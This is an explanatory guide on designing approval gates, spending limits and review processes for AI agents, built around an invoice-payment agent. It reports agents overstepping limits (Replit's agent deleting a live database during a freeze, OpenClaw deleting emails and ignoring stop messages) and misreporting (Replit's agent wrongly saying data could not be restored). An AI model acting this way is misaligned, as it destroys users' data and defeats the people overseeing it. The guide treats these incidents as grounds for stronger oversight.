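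Fewer payments are therefore worth reviewing when the reviewer is careless, even though the payments are as dangerous as before. A wrong payment of S$1,000 now falls below the threshold for review, so the company has to protect itself against such errors in some other way or help the clerk catch more of them.

The rule also doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a 1% error rate, an unreviewed payment of S$50,000 carries an expected loss of S$500, assuming the company recovers nothing. A clerk who catches 60% of errors reduces this to S$200, but one who catches 10% reduces it only to S$450. Either review is worth paying S$2 for. The finance director might still decide that an expected loss of S$450 is too high and forbid the agent to make such payments.

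The loss *L* can differ from the size of the payment. If the company usually recovers half of a mistaken payment, a loss of S$333 corresponds to a payment of about S$667. The S$5,000 limit used earlier would suit a more reliable agent, one that gets one payment in a thousand wrong. If the clerk catches 40% of those errors and the company recovers nothing, the threshold is S$5,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar model, which leaves out the detection rate but takes account of errors that spread. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one of them and *β* the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the average cost per action is

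(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than *c*, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors spread, some review can be worthwhile even when *h* is smaller than *c*, and the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), provided this is between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That fraction depends on an assumed rate of spread, but the model gives the company a reason to check a sample of small ledger entries, since a misread total can affect later payments.

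*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a cruder rule. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. Even an irreversible payment of S$3 would therefore need approval. The rule would create more requests, but the company could use it on the first day, before it knew how many errors its reviewers catch.

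### Where the rule fails

The finance director can estimate the cost of paying the wrong supplier, but not the cost of leaking every supplier's bank details. Any figure would be a guess, and a manager who wants fewer approvals can guess low. It is better to put actions that risk such a leak, or any other loss this hard to estimate, on the approval list or the forbidden list without trying to calculate the cost.

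The error rate is often unknown too, especially for a new agent. If its first 300 payments are all correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that error rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of making 300 correct payments in a row. It would take about 3,000 payments without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, and an update to the underlying model could make that record out of date. Fraud makes the estimate even less reliable, because a fraudster who learns that nobody checks payments under S$5,000 will send invoices for S$4,900.

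The detection rate also differs between kinds of error. A clerk may catch most duplicate invoices but miss every changed bank account if the approval request does not show that the account is new. When the detection rate is zero, the review is not justified, however large the possible loss, and the company has to improve the request.

The rule is least suitable for decisions about people. An employer that used it to screen job applicants would probably count only its own loss from missing a good candidate, which may be small if 200 people have applied. The rejected applicant bears most of the harm. The employer also cannot measure the error rate properly, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. X0PA's recruitment agents score and rank candidates, but recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and hire.

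A patient who is refused treatment is also owed a decision by a person who can hear their objection and change the outcome, however rarely the agent is wrong. A more accurate agent could spare some patients a harmful mistake, and a hospital can get much of that benefit by showing the agent's recommendation to a doctor, who then decides. The doctor's involvement does little for the patient, though, if the doctor accepts every recommendation without checking it.

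### Limits on totals

Even a well-chosen limit on single payments does not control their total. If the agent may pay up to S$100 without approval, it can make twenty payments of S$90 and spend S$1,800 without anyone seeing a request. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative sum violation in *Compositional Policy Violations*. In their example, an agent that buys office supplies makes three purchases of $90 in a day. Each is under its $100 limit, but the total exceeds a daily limit of $250, which checking each purchase separately cannot detect.

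This can happen without anyone intending it. A supplier might split a large order into several invoices for convenience, or a software fault might make the agent pay the same bill repeatedly. The invoice agent has the same weakness on a larger scale. It pays 380 invoices a day without approval, each for up to S$5,000, so up to S$1.9 million could leave the account in a day. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, finds that rules for single transactions also fail to stop agents from overspending through repeated or divided payments.

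The company therefore also needs cumulative limits, for example on each supplier and on all unapproved payments together. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines a maximum for each transaction with limits on rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A rolling daily total covers the last 24 hours, so an agent cannot spend one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after. The protocol also reserves the money as soon as it accepts a payment, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass a check against the same remaining budget.

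A company with several agents should make them share one limit on total exposure. In simulations for *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), total exposure grew with the number of agents even though each agent obeyed its own limit. Ten agents stayed within what the organisation could tolerate, but fifty reached 2.4 times that amount and a thousand reached 48 times. When agents had to reserve from a shared budget before acting, exposure stayed at about half the tolerated amount however many there were. Halting all the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. If news of the losses arrived late, the losses grew to 2.2 times the limit before the agents stopped.

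The timing of the check also matters. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks the file when it shows $210,000 in losses. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing checks the new total. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by checking an invoice for S$4,800 and then adding S$400 for delivery. The system should check the final amount immediately before it pays.

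### Actions that are only sometimes reversible

IMDA and Partnership on AI both list sending communications as irreversible, but whether an email can be reversed depends on its content and the mail system. If the system holds every email for ten minutes before sending it, someone can still cancel it. If the agent gives a colleague the wrong time for a meeting, a second email can correct the mistake, but it can't undo sending one supplier's bank details to another.

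Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. The system must have a complete record of that state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore the state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They use these conditions to sort actions into five classes. The table adds examples for the invoice agent.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
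|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Act | Reading a purchase order |
| R1: restorable | Act, then notify | Editing a draft that only the finance team can see |
| R2: compensable at a known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Recording an entry that an accountant can cancel with a second entry |
| R3: hard to recover | Ask every time | Paying the wrong supplier, who would have to return the money |
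| R4: irreversible | Never act without authorisation | Emailing bank details to an outsider |

An action does not belong in a lower class just because it has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a colleague change it afterwards. In all eight tests, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work. A company that restored last week's supplier file to remove a false bank account could lose a week of genuine updates. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore argues that organisations should describe undo by its consequences. For example, cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that someone has already copied.

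The company can also make some actions easier to reverse. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save the state of a file or database before any destructive action, and that a human approve irreversible actions that affect outside systems. A delay can leave time to cancel some of those actions. If the bank sends payments the next morning, the company can cancel a mistaken one overnight, but only if a person or a program checks the payments before they go out.

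Letting the agent judge reversibility for itself would be risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file was moved to the trash or deleted permanently. The models went ahead less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result changed their choices by at most 17 points, although this often determines whether an email can be taken back. Every model also asked for permission less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each feature had only 12 pairs, and some pairs differed in more than the intended feature. The results still give the finance director good reason to classify the actions herself.

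### Decisions for the invoice agent

The table below puts the invoice agent's main actions into the four classes. It keeps the S$5,000 limit and adds two invented cumulative limits on payments made without approval: S$10,000 a week for each supplier and S$300,000 a day in total. IMDA counts every payment as irreversible, so allowing small ones without approval is a deliberate exception that relies on those limits.

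| Action | Class | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, purchase orders and the ledger | None | Allow | It changes nothing, and every invoice requires it |
| Open outside websites | High-stakes | Forbid | The agent doesn't need them, and supplier data could leak |
| Record an invoice that matches its order | None | Allow | An accountant can cancel a wrong entry and checks a sample, since errors spread |
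| Delete a ledger entry | Irreversible | Forbid | A correcting entry has the same effect and keeps the history |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to S$5,000 to a known account, within both cumulative limits | Irreversible | Allow | The expected saving from a review is less than its cost |
| Pay more than S$5,000 | Irreversible | Ask | The possible loss justifies the clerk's time |
| Make a payment that would exceed a cumulative limit | Atypical | Ask | Someone may have split a large bill, or the agent may be repeating a payment |
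| Pay an invoice that doesn't match its order | Atypical | Ask | The error rate is probably much higher than for matching invoices |
| Make a first payment to a new account | Atypical | Ask | The clerk can phone the supplier on a number already on file |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High-stakes | Forbid | The agent may draft the change, but an employee confirms it with the supplier and enters it |
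| Pay more than S$1,000 from the marketing budget | User-defined | Ask | The head of marketing wants to approve these invoices |
| Send a standard acknowledgement to an address on file | Irreversible | Allow | The fixed text contains no sensitive data, and a mistake costs little |
| Write to a supplier about a dispute | High-stakes and irreversible | Ask | The message could commit the company to a payment |
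| Change its own limits or permissions | High-stakes | Forbid | The agent could remove every other restriction in this table |

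## Building an approval gate that the agent cannot skip

The company can enforce the finance director's decisions by putting software between the agent and the bank. The software could, for example, block any payment over S$5,000 until someone has approved it. This is safer than instructing the agent to ask before making such a payment.

### From proposal to payment

A language model cannot move money by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a structured message naming a tool and the values to use with it, and ordinary software then carries out the call. The approval gate belongs in that software. If the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier S$18,000, the sequence is as follows:

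1. The agent proposes a call that gives the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The gate looks up the call in the company's policy. Because the amount is above S$5,000, the policy requires approval.
3. The gate pauses the task and saves an exact copy of the call, along with the agent's identity and the point it had reached. The copy has to survive a restart, since the reviewer may not answer until tomorrow. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime.
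4. The gate sends an approval request to someone with authority over payments of that size.
5. The reviewer approves or rejects the payment, and the gate records who decided, when, and on which call.
6. After an approval, the gate checks that the policy still permits the payment and sends the saved call to the bank. After a rejection, it refuses the call. It then tells the agent the result, and the agent resumes.

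In pseudocode:

```
handle(agent, requester, proposed_call):
    call = exact_copy(proposed_call)
    rule = policy.find(agent, call)

    if rule is ALLOW:   return execute_once(call)
    if rule is not ASK: return refuse(call)    # forbidden, or no rule exists

    request = save(agent, requester, call, expiry_time)
    notify(rule.reviewers, request)
    answer = wait_for_answer_or_expiry(request)
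    record(request, answer)

    if answer is APPROVE
       and answer.reviewer is in rule.reviewers
       and answer.reviewer is not requester
       and policy.still_permits(call):
        return execute_once(call)
    return refuse(call)
```

The gate pays from its saved copy because a language model asked to write the call again may write it differently. It checks the policy a second time in case something has changed overnight. For example, other payments may have used up the supplier's weekly limit, or an employee may have corrected the supplier's account number.

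"Execute once" is hard to guarantee because a server that crashes just after sending a payment may restart with no record of it and send the money again. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank recognise and reject the duplicate.

The gate also depends on the agent having no other way to pay. An agent that had the bank password could skip the gate and pay directly. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of an open-source personal assistant, describes a way to keep credentials from the agent. The agent sends each request with a placeholder for the password or access key, and a separate service fetches the real credential from a secure store and inserts it. If the company's gate does this, the agent never holds the bank credential.

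A company with many agents can put the check at a shared gateway instead of building a separate check for each agent. IMDA suggests using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, to filter data, log actions and restrict which servers an agent can reach. The pharmaceutical company MSD is building a layer at its gateway that enforces policy while agents run, and plans to have it in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy.

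### Why an instruction is not enough

A gate like this is a system-level control, meaning that software outside the model enforces the limit and the model cannot disregard it. Telling the agent to ask first is a prompt-layer control, which is only an instruction to the model. The model will usually comply, but it may not, because its next action also depends on the emails, invoices and its own earlier work that it reads along with the instruction.

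IMDA prefers system-level controls, especially for higher-risk actions, partly because users tend to define prompt-layer limits inconsistently. One department might tell its agent to ask about "large" payments, while another specifies S$5,000. A rule in the gate is the same for everyone, and the finance director can change it in one place.

IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on a model can work best where a fixed rule is hard to write, as with harmful content, which takes many forms. The invoice agent's emails present a similar difficulty, since no simple rule can determine whether a message commits the company to a payment. The finance director avoided the problem by requiring approval for every email about a dispute. The gate then only has to check the type of message, provided that standard acknowledgements use a fixed template and all other emails wait for approval.

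The OpenClaw case study, published on 14 May 2026, recommends system-level approval where possible, particularly for high-stakes and irreversible actions, because instructions in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". OpenClaw takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, and by default it can open any file that the person who installed it can open. For the case study, IMDA drew on the experience of Singapore's Government Technology Agency and Cyber Security Agency and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

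IMDA also advises deployers to keep the most important safeguards, such as the off switch and the logs, in a separate system that the agent can neither access nor modify. An approval gate inside OpenClaw, for example, could fail along with the rest of the program. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and over 10 rated critical.

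The case study collects advice from people who have tried the software. It doesn't measure how often agents ignore an instruction to ask for approval, but two well-documented incidents show that agents have done so.

### Two agents that acted without approval

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

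The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Its explanations for deleting the database, including its claim that it panicked, deserve no more trust than its advice about recovery. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke that one too, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He concluded that such tools gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Under Masad's remedy, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, an agent working on the development copy can ignore a freeze without destroying live data.

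The second incident, in February 2026, involved OpenClaw. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot in which she sends three messages in three minutes telling the agent to stop, but it continues. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

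Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software compresses earlier material to make room, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. Her instruction to wait had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost.

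If Yue's diagnosis is right, repeating the instruction more forcefully at the start would not reliably have helped, because the software could have dropped that too. Like the original instruction, her messages telling the agent to stop relied on the model to comply. A gate on the delete command would have held the first deletion for her approval whether or not the model still had the instruction, and an off switch outside the agent would have let her end the task from her phone.

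Both accounts come largely from the users, and two incidents are too few to estimate how common such failures are. They do show that a prompt-layer control can fail during ordinary work, without an attacker, and after seeming reliable for some time.

### What one approval covers

An approval should apply to one exact call. If the clerk approves a payment of S$18,000 to an account ending in 4471, the approval should not be valid for any other amount or account, and the gate must check that the action it executes matches the one she approved. Some companies will also want standing approvals, which cover later actions of the same kind, but these need their own limits.

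If the reviewer edits the call, the edited version has to go through the policy again. Suppose the clerk, who can approve up to S$20,000, corrects the amount from S$18,000 to S$21,000 after finding a missing delivery charge. Even if the correction is right, the payment now needs approval from someone with a higher limit.

An approval should also expire. The clerk judged the payment on what she knew at the time, and the supplier may have cancelled the invoice by next week. IMDA wants an agent's permissions to expire too, but doesn't suggest how long they should last. A day would suit most payments, since it gives the reviewer time to phone the supplier. An approval to restart a server might need to expire in minutes. If the period is too short, requests lapse before anyone examines them, and the agent has to resubmit them, which adds to the reviewers' work.

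Reviewers should answer through a system that verifies their identity and checks their authority to approve that particular call. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel without further authentication, so a "yes" typed there would be poor evidence that the finance director approved the call. The agent must not be able to use the reviewer's account.

The person who requests a payment should not be the one who approves it. Accountants call this segregation of duties, and it means one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to send the money. With the invoice agent, the requester is not always obvious. If a clerk uploaded the invoice, she is the requester. If the agent found the invoice in its email, nobody in the company requested the payment directly, so the gate should prevent whoever raised the purchase order from approving the payment.

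This separation slows work down and isn't always worth it. A developer using a coding agent usually sets the task and approves the commands, which is reasonable as long as only the developer's own files are at risk. In a business with a single clerk, the owner could approve the clerk's payment requests, though payments would have to wait when the owner is away.

### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when reviewers are unreachable or when no policy covers it. If silence counted as consent, the agent could act without approval whenever no reviewer was available.

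Denial by default has costs, which IMDA doesn't discuss in detail. At 20 requests a day, a clerk who is ill for a working week leaves 100 payments unmade. If one of them is the S$18,000 invoice and the supplier charges a 1% late fee, the delay costs S$180. If 1% of such payments are wrong and the company recovers nothing, paying without approval also costs S$180 on average. Even when the average costs are equal, denial is the better default for payments, because the late fee is predictable and one wrong payment could cost the whole S$18,000. The payments that need approval are also more likely to be wrong than the rest.

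The balance is different when delay does harm. A clinic whose agent cannot reorder a medicine may run out of it. If an agent detects an intruder in an employee's account and nobody approves locking it, the intruder stays in. The company should decide in advance which outcome is safer in such cases. The clinic could let the agent order three days' supply without approval and hold the rest of the order. The security team could let the agent lock the account temporarily, and an employee could reverse the lock in the morning.

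Ordinary planning can prevent most of the harm from stalled requests. Each reviewer needs a deputy with the same authority, and the gate should pass an unanswered request to that deputy well before it expires. If a request expires, the gate should alert the use case owner and keep the proposed payment on file, so someone can revive the request without repeating the agent's work. The revived request still needs a fresh approval.

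The company should also check what the agent does before it reaches the gate. If the agent has already told a supplier that the money is on its way, refusing the payment makes that message false. The agent should send the message only after the payment. Managers will want to switch off a gate that causes too many problems like this, so making refusals less disruptive helps to keep it in place.

### Fixing the authority before the run

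The human resources director sets the terms of each month's run of Terminal 3's payroll agent in advance, in the digital credential described earlier, so the agent does not need approval at each step. The director makes the decision when there is time to think, and no reviewer has to be available while the agent works. At a hypothetical company with 300 employees, the director would approve one set of terms instead of 300 salaries.

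Every action the agent takes goes through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that keeps its data and computations separate from other software. The hardware compares each action with the terms in the credential, blocks any action outside them before it happens and logs the attempt. According to IMDA, this applies whether faulty reasoning or a malicious prompt caused the action.

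The hardware also stores the employees' identity numbers, salaries and bank details. The agent never receives them and works with reference codes instead, so it has no bank details to leak. This should also make it hard for the agent to send a salary to an account number that it has misread or invented, but it does not help if the stored account number is already wrong.

The terms still leave room for mistakes. If base salaries come to S$1.5 million and the director sets the maximum transfer 5% higher, the agent could overpay by S$75,000 in total without exceeding the limit. The design also does not ensure that the director reads the terms. A director who issues nearly the same credential every month could start doing it out of habit, and a single careless decision would then cover the whole payroll.

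This approach suits payroll because the employees, the rates and the approximate total are known in advance. Supplier invoices vary more, but the company could still use the approach for rent and other regular bills by fixing the account and the amount for a year, and keep individual approval for everything else. It would also need a way to handle exceptions, such as a bonus agreed halfway through the month, because the hardware blocks any payment that departs from the terms.

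### Testing the gate before launch

As well as watching the agent work, the company should test the gate separately by sending calls straight to it, using a test version of the bank's system. A well-behaved agent may never attempt a forbidden payment, so watching it work may not show whether the gate would stop one.

IMDA recommends testing the gate by attempting forbidden actions, because a policy can look correct and still not take effect, for example if a setting in the underlying network interferes. It also advises testing that approval is triggered in long, multi-step tasks and checking what happens after a refusal. In its example, someone asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", and the agent should pause, show a preview and wait before it deletes anything.

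For the invoice agent, the tests might include the following:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send the gate a payment of S$5,001 | It holds the payment and notifies a reviewer |
| Send a call that no rule covers | It refuses the call |
| Remove the instruction to ask from the agent's prompt, then repeat the tests | The results do not change |
| Reject a payment | The bank receives nothing, and the agent does not try to pay in another way |
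| Leave a request unanswered | The deputy receives it, and it later expires without payment |
| Have the requester approve the payment | The gate does not accept the approval |
| Restart the server while a request is waiting | The request is still there, and approval produces one payment |
| Run a full day's 400 invoices in one session | The gate holds every payment that needs approval |

The last test is included because Yue's instruction failed only on an inbox of realistic size. Testers should check the results in the bank's test system and the gate's log rather than rely on the agent's report, because Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could recover his data.

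Two rates summarise the results. The first is the share of actions needing approval that the gate held. The company should not accept a result of 199 out of 200, because a fixed rule that fails once has a fault that someone can find and repair. The second is the share of permitted actions that the gate held by mistake. If it wrongly held 3% of the 380 payments that the agent may make alone each day, reviewers would receive about 11 unnecessary requests on top of the 20 they expect.

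A separate measure is how often the model itself asks for confirmation. This matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a click can be harmless or can submit an order, and outside software may struggle to tell which. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an agent that uses a web browser, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of several protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats user confirmations during computer use as a separate safety topic, alongside avoiding accidental data destruction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, developers can set their own confirmation policies for that earlier model.

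Any such confirmation rate tells a deployer something about the model, but the deployer should still measure the rate on its own tasks. Even if a model asked for approval before 95% of critical actions, a company with 20 of them a day would have one go ahead without approval on an average day. The developer may also define a critical action differently from the company's finance director, who wants to see the first payment to a new account, however small.

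The company has to repeat the tests whenever the agent, the model or the gate changes. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a review, such as model updates and tool modifications. Some software will need frequent retesting. OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by 27 April 2026, about five months after its launch.

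## Keeping approval requests to a number people can review

If the clerk has stopped reading approval requests, she can approve a wrong payment even when the approval gate holds every payment it should. The rule for deciding when a review is worthwhile is based on a fixed detection rate for the clerk. If that rate falls as the number of requests grows, each extra request also makes her worse at judging the others, so the company needs to limit how many she gets.

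### What people do with frequent requests

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times in one task. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

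Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The later post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more closely, though they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that part of the rise may come from users adjusting a product that asked about every action by default. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive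 sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

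Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making automated checks the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people guarding their own systems might do better. The decline during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

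*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was partly or wholly permanent.

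These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people whose agents caused no trouble had nothing to report. They also include 83 weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Better reviewing would solve only part of the problem, since model mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

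If reviewers tire, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a guard that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions below a chosen score and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. The person's reliability is

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))**

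where *load* is the number of requests the person has received so far and *C* is the number they can handle before they start to tire. Reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action when they see one.

With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then reliability falls by two percentage points with each new one. At the 40th request, 15 past capacity, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.7. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

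Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Capacity *C* | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
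| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too few requests, it allows dangerous actions itself. If it escalates all 125, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is least reliable on the last 61. The best policy escalates 80, but 42% of the dangerous actions still get through. That figure is high partly because Turan chose mostly hard cases, which the guard scored badly.

This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The curve also overrates fresh reviewers, because it assumes they make no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. And it counts requests without allowing for breaks, so a reviewer who takes a lunch break after the 60th request comes back just as tired.

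Turan also measured how far reviewers agree on what is risky, using Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares the agreement among several raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Turan's value was 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement. However, the three raters were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The result shows how much a model's judgment changes with the role it is given, and human reviewers could agree more or less. Disagreement should matter less for the invoice agent, because whether an account belongs to the supplier is a question of fact.

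The useful part of the model for a company is that every request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. The finance director cannot use the model to work out whether her clerk can review 25 requests a day or 100. An attacker can also exploit a high volume of requests, so limiting the number is a security measure as well as a convenience.

### When to ask during a long task

Suppose the invoice agent spends 15 minutes reconciling a supplier's yearly statement in 30 steps. If the clerk checks only the final result, a figure misread in step 4 may spoil the 26 steps after it. Checking every step would be about as much work for her as doing the reconciliation herself.

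Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of approval requests as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to minimise the expected time for the whole task. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people checked whether the result was right, read through the agent's history from the start to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the steps that followed. The researchers' model estimates how long these activities take and uses the estimates to place the confirmation points.

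A simplified formula, written for this example rather than taken from their paper, shows the trade-off. If the agent stops for a check every *k* steps, the average time per step is roughly

**t + c/k + p × (d + kt/2)**

where *t* is the time the agent needs for a step, *c* the time a check takes, *p* the chance that a step goes wrong, and *d* the time to find and correct an error. More steps between checks mean less time spent checking, so *c*/*k* falls. But an error then spoils more work, on average about half the steps since the last check, so *kt*/2 rises. The total is smallest when

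**k = √(2c / (p × t))**

If a step and a check each take 30 seconds and 5% of steps go wrong, the agent should stop for a check about every six steps, or about every 14 if only 1% go wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 participants supervise agents in three kinds of task, once with the intermediate confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate confirmations cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Making fewer requests is therefore not always more efficient.

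The study measures efficiency more than safety. A model that minimises time includes the minutes needed to deal with a payment to the wrong account, but not the money. The company could use such a schedule to space out checks in work it can redo, such as the reconciliation, and keep the approval gate on payments regardless of the schedule.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. The agent needs to ask for approval less often there because its mistakes stay inside.

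According to IMDA, the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) let its developers run coding agents in sandboxes after finding that approvals were a mental burden. It had given them Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, developers could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. The sandboxes are optional and built into the operating system, and they let an agent run some commands without constantly asking for approval. GovTech is now extending the rollout to other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. IMDA doesn't say how far the number of requests fell or whether the remaining ones got more attention.

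Sandboxes can also interfere with an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues found a poor fit between the two in 41 of their reports, for example when the sandbox blocked a test suite or a project build. Some agents then ask to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files it is allowed to change. The invoice agent could read documents and prepare entries inside a sandbox, but a payment can take effect only outside it.

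### Standing approvals

A standing approval can last for a session, for a project or for good, and Tencent's CodeBuddy uses different durations for different actions. IMDA gives these defaults:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | None needed |
| Edit files | Lasts for the session |
| Run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system | Permanent for that project or command |
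| Make a network request | Needed |
| Use an external tool | Follows rules to allow, ask or deny, with a trust check when a new tool server first connects |

Approval of a shell command can last longer than approval of an edit, which is odd because a shell command can also change or delete files. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, shell commands bypassed the limits on an agent's built-in file tools. CodeBuddy's check for atypical commands reduces this danger, but only when the software detects them.

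Users often grant standing approvals to make the prompts stop. In a study of 16 people reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The paper also tests a system that confines every standing approval to a set boundary. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

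Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they set the rules calmly beforehand. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven overreached, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

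The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting them. The group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and overly generous "allow" rules let through only 15. Because Yan compared whole designs, the study cannot show why people with rules approved more, though writing the rules may have made them feel already protected.

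A company can avoid some of these problems by having the finance director, rather than the clerk who answers the requests, write standing approvals. Each one should name the account, the maximum amount and an end date. The company's one-year approval of its fixed rent payment meets this standard, but a permanent approval of "payments to known suppliers" would not. The end date matters because such permissions accumulate and nothing systematically narrows them again, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

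### Approving a plan or a batch

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The plan might list 12 invoices to pay, two to query and one to leave until the supplier sends a credit note. The clerk can judge how the payments fit together and strike one out before the agent starts work.

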